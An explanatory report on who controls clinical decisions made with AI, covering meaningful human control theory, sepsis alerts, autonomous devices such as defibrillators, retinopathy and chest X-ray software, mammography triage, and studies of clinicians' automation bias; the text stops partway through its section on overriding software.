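# Who is in control when AI makes clinical decisions

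## What does it mean to be in control of a clinical decision?

Automated systems now read scans, recommend treatments, assist in surgery and sort patients by urgency (triage). An automated system here means any device or software that produces a clinical output by itself, from a fixed rule to a large language model. Several parties shape what such a system does to a patient. A company builds it (the developer), a hospital or clinic puts it to use (the deployer), a regulator allows it onto the market, a clinician may or may not read its output, and the patient may never learn that it exists. Each can change only some things about the result, so who is in control depends on what control means.

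Many of these systems are decision support, meaning they inform or recommend while a clinician makes the decision. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) dates such tools to the 1960s and distinguishes them from systems that replace the decision-maker. In medicine, an autonomous system is one whose output takes effect without a clinician first deciding on that case. Autonomy in this sense has little to do with capability, so a fixed rule can be autonomous, while a very capable language model that only drafts advice is decision support.

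A human in the loop must approve each output before it takes effect, while a human on the loop supervises the system as it runs and can step in. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives examples of both from clinical trials. With a human in the loop, software picks candidates for a trial and a researcher confirms the picks. With a human on the loop, software processes reports of non-serious adverse events and passes on only those it cannot handle. The paper adds a human in command, who holds final authority over the system, but its example, a researcher who approves, changes or rejects the software's safety predictions, looks much like a human in the loop. These terms describe the person's role, but not what they can see, how much time they have or what they can change.

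### Cause, control, responsibility and liability

Suppose an emergency department patient's infection is turning into sepsis, a disordered response to infection that damages the organs and can kill. Software scores every patient's risk, but this patient's score stays just below the alert threshold. Antibiotics start hours late, and the patient dies.

The bacteria, a slow laboratory, a nurse who was busy with someone else, and the engineer who set the warning threshold were all among the causes of the death, in the sense that it might not have happened without them. Control is the ability to steer an outcome, so that it would have been different if there had been good reason to change it, and this takes more than being one of the causes. The nurse had very little control because no warning reached her. The people who set the threshold had more, but only over outcomes for patients in general,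 not this one.

Moral responsibility concerns whether it is fair to blame or praise someone for what happened. It normally depends on control, but the person may have had that control at an earlier point. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of a drunk driver, who cannot drive safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Kozlovski distinguishes three senses of "responsible": being a fit target for blame (accountability), being the person who can explain the decision (answerability), and having one's own values show in the act (attributability). A doctor who follows an opaque recommendation may be the person everyone asks to explain the decision, yet be unable to explain it.

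Liability is the legal question of who must pay compensation or face a penalty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that strict liability needs only a fairly simple causal kind of control, so a company can owe money for a harm even when nobody deserves blame. Criminal responsibility typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. They therefore warn that if lawmakers, anxious to hold some human answerable for a machine, pick a person who lacked those things, the result may be unfair and hard for courts to enforce.

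### Where control sits in a sepsis alert

One clinical decision can involve many separate choices, as a real sepsis alert shows. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar et al., 2024) describes COMPOSER, a neural network that two emergency departments of the University of California San Diego switched on in December 2022. Every hour it uses a patient's laboratory results, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and medication to score the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. If a case differs too much from those in its training data, it returns "indeterminate" instead of a score.

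People choose what the software is built to predict. Sepsis, for example, has no single test, so somebody has to define it. For their evaluation, Boussina and colleagues counted patients as septic only if, among other criteria, doctors had drawn a blood culture and given at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated would not count as a case.

The next choice is the threshold, the score at which the output turns into an alert. The San Diego team set it to catch 80% of sepsis cases. They expected to miss the other fifth and, based on earlier work, accepted about four false alarms for each true one. A lower threshold would miss fewer cases but interrupt clinicians more often. A hospital can't simply copy another hospital's threshold. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues,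 2026) tested the second version of a model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. The score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another.

Then somebody has to see the alert. In San Diego, it appears only when the nurse opens the patient's chart. The team chose nurses because they open charts often, whereas an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and not look at a given chart for a while.

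The nurse can answer the alert in three ways: no infection suspected, treatment or tests already in progress, or "will notify MD immediately". Nurses chose the last for about 55% of alerts. "No infection suspected" silences the alert for eight hours, and the other two for twelve. The nurse does not prescribe, but her answer is associated with large differences in care. For an 80-year-old man who did have sepsis, the study's statistical model estimated the time from arrival to antibiotics at 7.7 hours if the nurse chose to notify a doctor and 14.5 hours if she suspected no infection. Part of that gap may exist because nurses notified doctors about the patients who looked sickest.

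Whoever writes the rule for silencing repeat alerts also exercises a form of control. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) simulated an eight-hour mute on past data from Epic's model at three hospitals near Boston. They scored how well the predictions separated patients who would soon develop sepsis from those who would not, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. Muting lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, true ones. The model had not been tuned locally, so the drop might be smaller for one that had.

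Last, someone checks afterwards. The San Diego team follows the incoming data on a dashboard, measures the alert's accuracy every two weeks and has decided in advance how far performance may fall before they retrain the model. After the launch, 9.5% of septic patients died, against the 11.4% that the team's statistical model predicted without the alert. The study compared patients before and after the launch, with no comparison group of departments without the alert, and only one of the two hospitals showed a significant fall in deaths. Even if the whole gain is real, this design cannot show which of the choices along the way produced it.

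Developers can also move a choice from clinicians to software. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a successor in which scores above 0.75 still go straight to the nurse, but a language model first examines those between 0.50 and 0.75. For those scores, the nurse gets an alert only if the language model finds a suspicion of bacterial infection and ranks severe sepsis among its five most likely diagnoses. The language model therefore does some of the sifting that nurses did in the original version.

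### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people understand a system well enough, and have enough time and power over it, to be responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven found it popular but almost undefined. They set out to define it in a way that engineers could design for.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a stranger in need across the street, agree that he ought to help and still be unable to leave the house. His behaviour comes from his own mind but does not respond to his reasons. A brainwashed person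 acts on reasons that belong to somebody else, so the process is not his own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process beyond one person's mind to include the machine, its operators and the interface between them. They then turn the two parts of the theory into two necessary conditions for human control, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the case. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts the classic engineering view of control, which focuses on the operational link between controller and machine, with the view that control depends on how far the machine's behaviour varies with the controller's reasons. Whether a system meets the tracking condition therefore depends on how it would behave if the reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and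 van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that always distinguished wolves from huskies correctly, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The sepsis alert tracks the facts if it would appear when this patient was heading for sepsis and stay silent when she was not. On its own, COMPOSER falls well short on both counts. However, the theory requires only a level of reliability that is reasonable for the purpose. It also applies to the software and the staff together, so a nurse who weeds out false alarms improves the tracking. The first version of Epic's sepsis model had a deeper fault, which was that its predictors included antibiotics. Wong and colleagues list this among the possible reasons for its poor results in outside tests. A score that rises because a doctor has already ordered antibiotics tracks the doctor's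 suspicion more than the patient's condition.

Being in control of a clinical decision involves considering the goal of treatment as well as the patient's condition. COMPOSER's alert stays off once staff have begun comfort care, which aims to relieve symptoms rather than cure. This rule depends on the goal of treatment, not on whether the patient is infected. Under the published rules, the alert would still go off for a patient who had refused intensive treatment but had not yet begun comfort care.

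The definition requires the reasons to be human but leaves open whose should count. They could be the nurse's, the designer's or the legislator's. They could also be bad reasons, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat meaningful control as necessary for a good system but not sufficient. A hospital that raised its threshold to spare its staff, knowing that more patients would die, might still have its alert under control. Kozlovski adds that reasons, once weighed, do not always favour a single course of action, which seems especially awkward for thresholds. Catching more sepsis means giving more antibiotics to people who do not need them, and there may be no single correct balance between the two. Two hospitals could then choose different thresholds and claim with equal justification that their alerts track the reasons that matter.

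Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overrates the weapon. Tracing fails here because neither the programmers nor the commander have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. The same could happen with a sepsis alert if a data scientist knows that it misses a fifth of cases but counts on the nurse to catch them, while the nurse assumes that a patient without an alert is safe.

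San Diego's preparations should help staff understand the system. Before the launch, physicians reviewed its alerts in real time while it ran silently, and nurses received training and feedback. It is less clear how much understanding is enough. Kozlovski points out that the framework deliberately leaves open whether a person must know a system's inner logic or only how it usually behaves. The difference is large for a proprietary model, because a hospital can measure how often the model is right without seeing how it works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assign part of the responsibility to designers. A pilot ought to check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will let him do his duty, but he can do so only if the makers built them to allow that check. On this view, tracing is meant to prevent harm as much as to identify who is to blame for it.

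These two conditions help explain why having a human in the loop does not amount to control. The person may influence some parts of the process but not the ones that matter more. A nurse can respond to an alert, but she cannot trigger one for a patient whose score is too low. She may also lack information or options; Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a description of someone "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". Even a person whose action does make a difference may be unable to respond well under the circumstances, or to judge what the system is capable of. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also hold that control does not strictly require a human in the loop. A person can control an effect from a distance in space and time, so a highly autonomous system could in principle remain under meaningful human control if its makers and users confined it to the right tasks.

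### What the medical literature has made of the idea

Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, reviewed how writers on health use the concept of meaningful human control. They searched five databases for texts up to 27 September 2021 that combined the exact phrase "meaningful human control" with a word for health, medicine or clinics. They added AI ethics guidelines from an earlier collection and had 42 records after screening. They coded 168 passages for who was supposed to make control possible, who exercised it, who judged whether it existed, and what it was for. The search would have missed an article about doctors overruling software if the article never used the phrase, so the review covers only part of what medicine knows about control.

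Hille and colleagues sort their findings into three strands, and propose these as a better way to think about control in health.

| Strand | Question | Named most often |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling control | Who creates the conditions for it? | Designers 19, legislators 6, researchers 4 |
| Enacting control | Who exercises it? | Clinicians 25, patients 5, designers 4 |
| Evaluating control | Who judges whether it exists? | Executive authorities 2 |

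The figures count codes given to passages, not articles, so a few long discussions can weigh heavily, but the pattern is fairly clear. Writers expect designers to make control possible and clinicians to exercise it. They seldom give patients a part, and they hardly ever say who should evaluate control. Hille and colleagues think this is too narrow and want the strands to form a cycle, with evaluators reporting back to the people who enable and exercise control. In San Diego the strands overlapped because several of the people who evaluated the alert had also developed it.

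The most frequent code was "unspecified", which applied to between 103 and 161 of the 168 passages, depending on the heading. In 124 passages, no purpose for control was given, and 28 of the 42 records had only one or two paragraphs on the subject. Writers who discuss the conditions of control agree that tracking and tracing are central, but these two conditions come up in only eight records, and not always with their full content. Hille and colleagues call this the theoretical gap, meaning that people treat the concept as finished when nobody has worked it out for health.

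Their review also complicates the link between control and responsibility. On the usual view, a clinician can be responsible for an outcome only if there was control, but clinicians may also have a prior duty to ensure that there is control. Fanny Ficuciello and colleagues, writing on surgical robots, suggest that a surgeon who neglected to exercise control could be responsible for the damage a robot does, while one who carefully did what control required could rebut the charge. They also suggest that in some emergencies the patient's good may require giving up human control and letting the robot act, which is one of the few criticisms the review found.

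Hille and colleagues describe a "labelling gap", the risk that people will justify using a system because it is labelled as being under meaningful human control (MHC). Using such a system in a particular setting may still be irresponsible, so establishing control does not replace the ethical judgement about whether to use it. In *Outgrowing the infancy?*, a blog post about the review, Hille, Hummel and Braun compare this risk to greenwashing and call it "MHC-washing". For example, a hospital could settle exactly who controls the sepsis alert and still not know whether its benefits justified any harm to patients without sepsis. Boussina and colleagues did not measure the alert's effect on these patients, some of whom may have received antibiotics they did not need.

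## Which clinical decisions do machines already take?

Some automated systems already act on patients without a clinician deciding first. Defibrillators determine whether a shock is allowed, and insulin pumps adjust doses. Imaging software diagnoses an eye disease, signs off normal chest X-rays and determines how many radiologists read a mammogram. People can do much more about some of these systems' outputs than others, and a classification from the American Medical Association (AMA) helps describe the differences.

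### Assistive, augmentative and autonomous

The AMA maintains CPT, the codes that US doctors use to describe and bill for their services. Its *CPT Appendix S*, which an editorial panel revised in May 2026, sorts software into three classes by its output and the role of that output in care. Assistive software presents clinically relevant data without calculating a score or drawing a conclusion, so a physician has to interpret the data. Augmentative software calculates something new from its input, such as a risk score, which contributes to the patient's care but is not a diagnosis. San Diego's sepsis score probably belongs in this class. Autonomous software interprets the data with no physician taking part at the time, and gives a definite diagnosis, recommends a specific action or starts one.

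Autonomous software has three levels. Level I software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician or other qualified professional must accept or reject it. At level II, an action follows unless someone stops it, and the software must first give them a reasonable opportunity to do so, for example by sending an alert. Level III software starts treatment by itself and continues unless someone stops it, while a physician reviews its performance, typically over many interventions. An earlier version of these definitions, the AMA's *Appendix S Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, required only an "alert/opportunity for override" at level II and did not mention review at level III.

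The AMA's use of "autonomous" is broad, and level I includes some software that is really decision support, because a physician still decides on every case. Applied to five systems, the AMA's definitions give roughly these results:

| System | Input | Output | Who can stop it | Nearest AMA class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated external defibrillator | Heart rhythm | Shock or no shock | The bystander | Autonomous, level depends on the model |
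| Closed-loop insulin delivery | Glucose readings | Insulin dose | The patient | Autonomous, level III |
| IDx-DR (retinopathy) | Photographs of the retina | Disease found or not found | The primary care clinician | Autonomous, level I |
| ChestLink (chest X-rays) | Chest X-ray | Signed report of a normal film | The doctor who ordered the film | Autonomous, level I |
| AI in the MASAI trial (mammography) | Mammogram | Risk score and marks on the image | The radiologist, for the diagnosis | Augmentative score, assistive marks |

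### Shocks and insulin doses

In some cardiac arrests, the heart quivers or races instead of pumping, and only an electric shock can restore a useful rhythm. An automated external defibrillator (AED) lets a bystander give that shock before the ambulance arrives. The bystander sticks pads on the patient's chest, the device records the heart's electrical activity (the ECG), and an algorithm checks for the two rhythms that a shock can treat, ventricular fibrillation and rapid ventricular tachycardia. If it finds neither, the device will not deliver a shock, and the bystander cannot override it. If it finds one, the bystander has to press a button to deliver the shock on many models, while fully automatic models deliver it themselves. The bystander can still prevent the shock by removing the pads or, on models with a shock button, by not pressing it.

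*Machine Learning Techniques for the Detection of Shockable Rhythms* summarises the American Heart Association's accuracy targets for these algorithms. A device should recognise more than 90% of shockable rhythms. It should withhold the shock for more than 95% of the others, and for more than 99% of normal rhythms. The targets are stricter about unnecessary shocks than about missed ones, which reflects a judgement people made, long before any particular arrest, about which harm is worse.

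AEDs seem to meet these targets in adults. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing* covers 285 cardiac arrests outside hospital and 3,144 decisions. The device recognised 94.9% of shockable rhythms and withheld the shock in at least 99.3% of each type of non-shockable rhythm. However, every patient had received a shock recommendation at the first analysis, so the 94.9% may exclude some people whose shockable rhythm the device missed at the start. In children, the device in *Automated external defibrillator* missed 9 of 85 shockable rhythms and wrongly advised a shock for 3 of 1,515 others. Seven of the nine misses came from just 12 recordings of faint fibrillation or rapid tachycardia.

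An AED also directs the rescuer. Chest compressions distort the ECG, so rescuers normally stop every two minutes while the device analyses the rhythm. *A Reliable Method for Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* notes that these pauses reduce the chance of survival. The device used in the 285 arrests could do some of its analysis during compressions.

The main reason to let an AED decide whether to shock is time, since the first person to reach the patient often cannot read an ECG. The AMA's levels fit this situation badly because they presuppose a physician. A bystander who follows a recorded instruction to press a button is hardly exercising the judgement that level I requires.

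Closed-loop insulin systems, used mostly by people with type 1 diabetes, make small treatment decisions day and night. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a controller predicts where the level is heading, and a pump gives more or less insulin. The patient and the diabetes team choose settings beforehand, such as the target glucose level, and in most systems the patient still has to enter meals. The patient can also suspend the pump or return to manual dosing. No clinician could approve each dose in time, so clinicians review the record afterwards and adjust the settings.

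This arrangement matches level III closely, except that the person best placed to intervene is the patient. Insulin dosing is also one of the fields with AMA codes. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* counts 43 codes that carry one of the three labels, up from one in 2021. In a closed loop, the next glucose readings show whether the last doses were about right, but a faulty sensor would give wrong readings to both the controller and the patient.

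### Diabetic retinopathy

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The trial tested IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which makes the diagnosis in a primary care office.

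A member of the clinic's staff photographs both eyes. One algorithm checks within seconds whether the four pictures are good enough, and if they are not, the operator tries again or uses drops to widen the pupils. Separate detectors then look for typical signs of retinopathy, such as small haemorrhages, and a further algorithm combines their results into a single answer. The system reports that more than mild retinopathy is present, that it is not, or that the pictures are too poor to tell. Guidelines already recommended a specialist evaluation for people with more than mild disease and a return visit in a year for everyone else.

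The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Existing staff ran the system after four hours of training. For comparison, expert photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of the retina's thickness, and a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. IDx had discussed the pass marks with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) beforehand.

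Both the software and the reference standard gave a result for 819 people. The software detected more than mild disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with more than mild disease that it caught) was 87.2%, against a pass mark of 85%. Its specificity (the share of the others that it cleared) was 90.7%, against 82.5%. It found all 16 people with the most advanced form. Earlier studies using the same standard had put the sensitivity of ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly at between 33% and 73%.

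The reading centre had no complete grading for 40 people, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Another 33 people received no diagnosis because their photographs were too poor, and ten of them had the disease. An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop from that figure partly to the stricter comparison and partly to photographs taken by ordinary clinic staff, which suggests that accuracy depends on the clinic as well as on the software.

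IDx-DR tests for diabetic retinopathy and can miss signs of other eye diseases. In the trial, it flagged only five of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and only half of the 26 people with signs that can point to macular degeneration. The trial was not designed to measure accuracy for these conditions, and IDx-DR is not meant to detect them. A patient could still take a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy.

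In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and no clinician has to interpret the images. The primary care clinician can reject the result, so level I fits, but Abràmoff and colleagues acknowledge that these clinicians may not feel comfortable evaluating a retina themselves. Their power to reject is therefore of little use without a second opinion. An eye specialist examines the patient after a false alarm and can correct the mistake, but after a missed case nobody may look at the retina again for a year.

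Use has since spread to more than 1,000 clinics, according to a manufacturer's figure cited in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, which also notes that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* reports that the system sends its result straight to the patient's health record. In ACCESS, a randomised trial summarised in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye examination to 100%. This is strong evidence that giving results on the spot gets people screened, but completion rates don't measure how often the results are right. The same review notes that removing the clinician also removes a continual source of feedback.

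Newer products do the same job with different equipment. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a successor that uses one photograph per eye, taken with a handheld camera, and covers less of the retina. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, tested a competitor, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. The successor's developer funded the first study, and most of the second study's authors work for AEYE-DS's developer, so independent checks in ordinary clinics would be valuable.

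### Normal chest X-rays

There are too few people to read chest X-rays. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, put the UK's shortfall of radiologists at 30% and the number of X-rays that have waited more than 30 days for a report at about 330,000. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that disease appears in only 1% to 20% of chest X-rays, depending on the study. Software that could safely sign off some of the rest would therefore save radiologists much of their time.

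ChestLink, software from the company Oxipit, reports and signs off chest X-rays with no abnormal findings, and all others go to the radiologists' worklist, according to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. In *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, Oxipit claims that the slightest suspicion is enough to send an X-ray to a radiologist. ChestLink received the CE mark, which allows sale in Europe, in March 2022, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

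That caution limits how much work the software can save. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software tuned for autonomous use caught more than 99% of abnormal films but recognised only 28% to 67% of the normal ones. Radiologists would still have to read between a third and almost three quarters of the normal films, and the software's flag could bias them towards finding something.

Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a different product silently for a year at five hospital sites of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). It classified 12,422 of 63,083 films as normal. Experts reviewed the cases where the software and the radiologist disagreed, and found 31 clinically significant misses. Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05%, calculated as a share of all the films. For a patient whose film the software has called normal,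 the more relevant figure is 31 in 12,422, or about 1 in 400. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often radiologists miss such findings and how much harm the long waits do.

"Normal" is also harder to define than "more than mild retinopathy", and Nash and colleagues report no consensus on it. An X-ray that would be normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease might not be for a young one, and changes after an operation may be expected or urgent. Even a correct reading can lead to the wrong next step. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, but software that analyses only the image cannot take the smoking history or symptoms into account. In the workflow that Nash and colleagues propose, the doctor who ordered the X-ray, and who knows the patient, can still ask a radiologist to look at it.

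Nash and colleagues also warn that hospitals usually find reporting errors by comparing one radiologist's reading with another's, which is impossible if no radiologist has read the film. They suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the films that the software has classified as normal. This might also help radiologists stay confident about what normal looks like, since they would otherwise see mostly difficult and abnormal cases.

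Hospitals have tended to adopt autonomous reporting in steps. Oxipit begins each deployment by running ChestLink on the hospital's past films to estimate how many it could report. According to Oxipit, the Norwegian hospital trust Vestre Viken planned to start with radiologists checking ChestLink's preliminary reports and to consider autonomous use later. At Leiden University Medical Centre, an attempt at fully automated reports proved premature because the software lacked clinical context, and Oxipit says the project turned to separating normal from abnormal films. Nash and colleagues explain that UK rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign the final report, so a hospital cannot lawfully leave it to software.

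### One radiologist or two

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to regular mammography, and two radiologists normally read each set of images. The MASAI trial tested whether software could determine which women need the second reader. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings on the images. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes.

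Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. They first checked that it did not find fewer cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the first 80,033 women, it detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000, against 5.1 with standard reading, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites a later analysis in which detection was 29% higher (6.4 per 1,000 against 5.0) and radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower.

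Some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm, so higher detection alone does not prove that screening has improved. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

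The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly showed this. It did not show that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers, because the result is compatible with 35% fewer to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is correct as a count (82 against 93), but the difference could easily be chance. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers that were invasive, large or of an aggressive type were also less common with AI, but Gommers and colleagues present those comparisons as descriptive only.

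In the trial, the software both chose the number of readers and marked the images. This combination worked about as well as two readers or better and took much less of radiologists' time, but the trial cannot show how much each function contributed. Many Swedish regions have already started to adopt the combination.

MASAI is hard to classify under the AMA's scheme. A radiologist read every examination, so the risk score was augmentative and the marks were assistive. But the score alone determined whether a second radiologist would read the examination, without a clinician deciding for the individual woman. The AMA's classes depend on who interprets the result and who acts on it, so they can leave out decisions about how much human attention a patient receives.

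A software update can also change how many readers an examination gets. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the software on past Norwegian examinations. The older version, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would have sent more of these women to two readers. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, so most women with interval cancers would have had one reader with either version.

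### How common this is, and what the accepted cases share

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices does not show how many are autonomous. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) reports 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, for about 1,195 distinct devices. Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. The list has six fields, including the company, review panel and product code, but none shows whether a clinician must decide before the output takes effect. The FDA compiles the list mainly by searching for AI-related terms, so an autonomous device that runs on a simple fixed rule may not appear on it.

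The list suggests that autonomous devices are a small minority. Radiology accounts for 76.2% of the entries, and only ten entries come from the ophthalmic panel, which handles retinopathy systems. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* sorted 1,357 FDA listings by function and found that 57.5% interpret images or signals, 28.0% support decisions or make predictions, and 7.7% plan or support treatment. Most devices that interpret images or signals probably send their output to a clinician, but function alone does not show whether a device does so, since ChestLink and an ordinary X-ray aid both interpret images.

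The systems that people have allowed to decide all answer narrow questions, such as whether a heart rhythm calls for a shock. Researchers can check the answers against expert readings or later events. The next step is fixed in advance, whether that is a shock, a dose, a referral or a second reader. People can therefore exercise much of their control beforehand, by choosing the question, the threshold and the response and testing them together. Sepsis alerts are harder to mark right or wrong, which may be one reason San Diego's alert goes to a nurse instead of ordering antibiotics.

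The match is closest for defibrillators and weakest for chest X-rays, where experts disagree about what counts as normal and the right next step depends on the patient's history. AI prescribing, which Utah has begun to pilot, involves a broader question and more possible next steps. A chatbot that a patient consults alone may have none of these features, because the patient chooses the question and nobody has decided in advance what should happen after the answer.

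## Can clinicians correct a machine when they have the last word?

Most clinical software does not act by itself, and the usual safeguard is a clinician who can overrule it. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before they take effect. A clinician's decision to act against an output is called an override. The right to override appears to give clinicians control, because nothing happens to the patient unless a person agrees.

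Having the last word gives clinicians control only if they can reject the machine's wrong outputs and accept its right ones. Researchers have tested both abilities, and clinicians often do poorly at one or the other.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it in 27 radiologists who each read 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated every mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. There was no such product, and the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

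| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't apply directly to practice, since few hospitals would keep software that was wrong on 30% of mammograms. Diagnostic Imaging also notes that nobody read the images without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how the same radiologists would have done alone.

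AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer experiment in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the software wrongly indicated no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and more briefly. This suggests that the bias works by changing where readers look, so they may never see the evidence that would have led them to reject the suggestion.

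One popular remedy is for the software to explain its predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, with clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. The clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases with the help of a model's predictions, some of which the researchers had systematically biased. Some clinicians also saw explanations. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary (2023), the standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while the biased model lowered it by 11.3, and explanations did not undo this loss. They failed to do so even though they showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Explanations can even make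 matters worse. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which they increased doctors' agreement with the diagnoses despite containing errors.

Language models give their advice in fluent prose, which may make it harder to doubt. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

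Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. NEJM Clinician adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The scores also average over all six cases, only three of which had errors, so the loss on those three was probably about twice as large. But both groups had AI advice, so the trial does not show whether doctors would be better off without it.

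Some developers make their models cite sources so that a doctor can check the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built such a system for dermatology, CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and citations, judged whether the citations supported the answers, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

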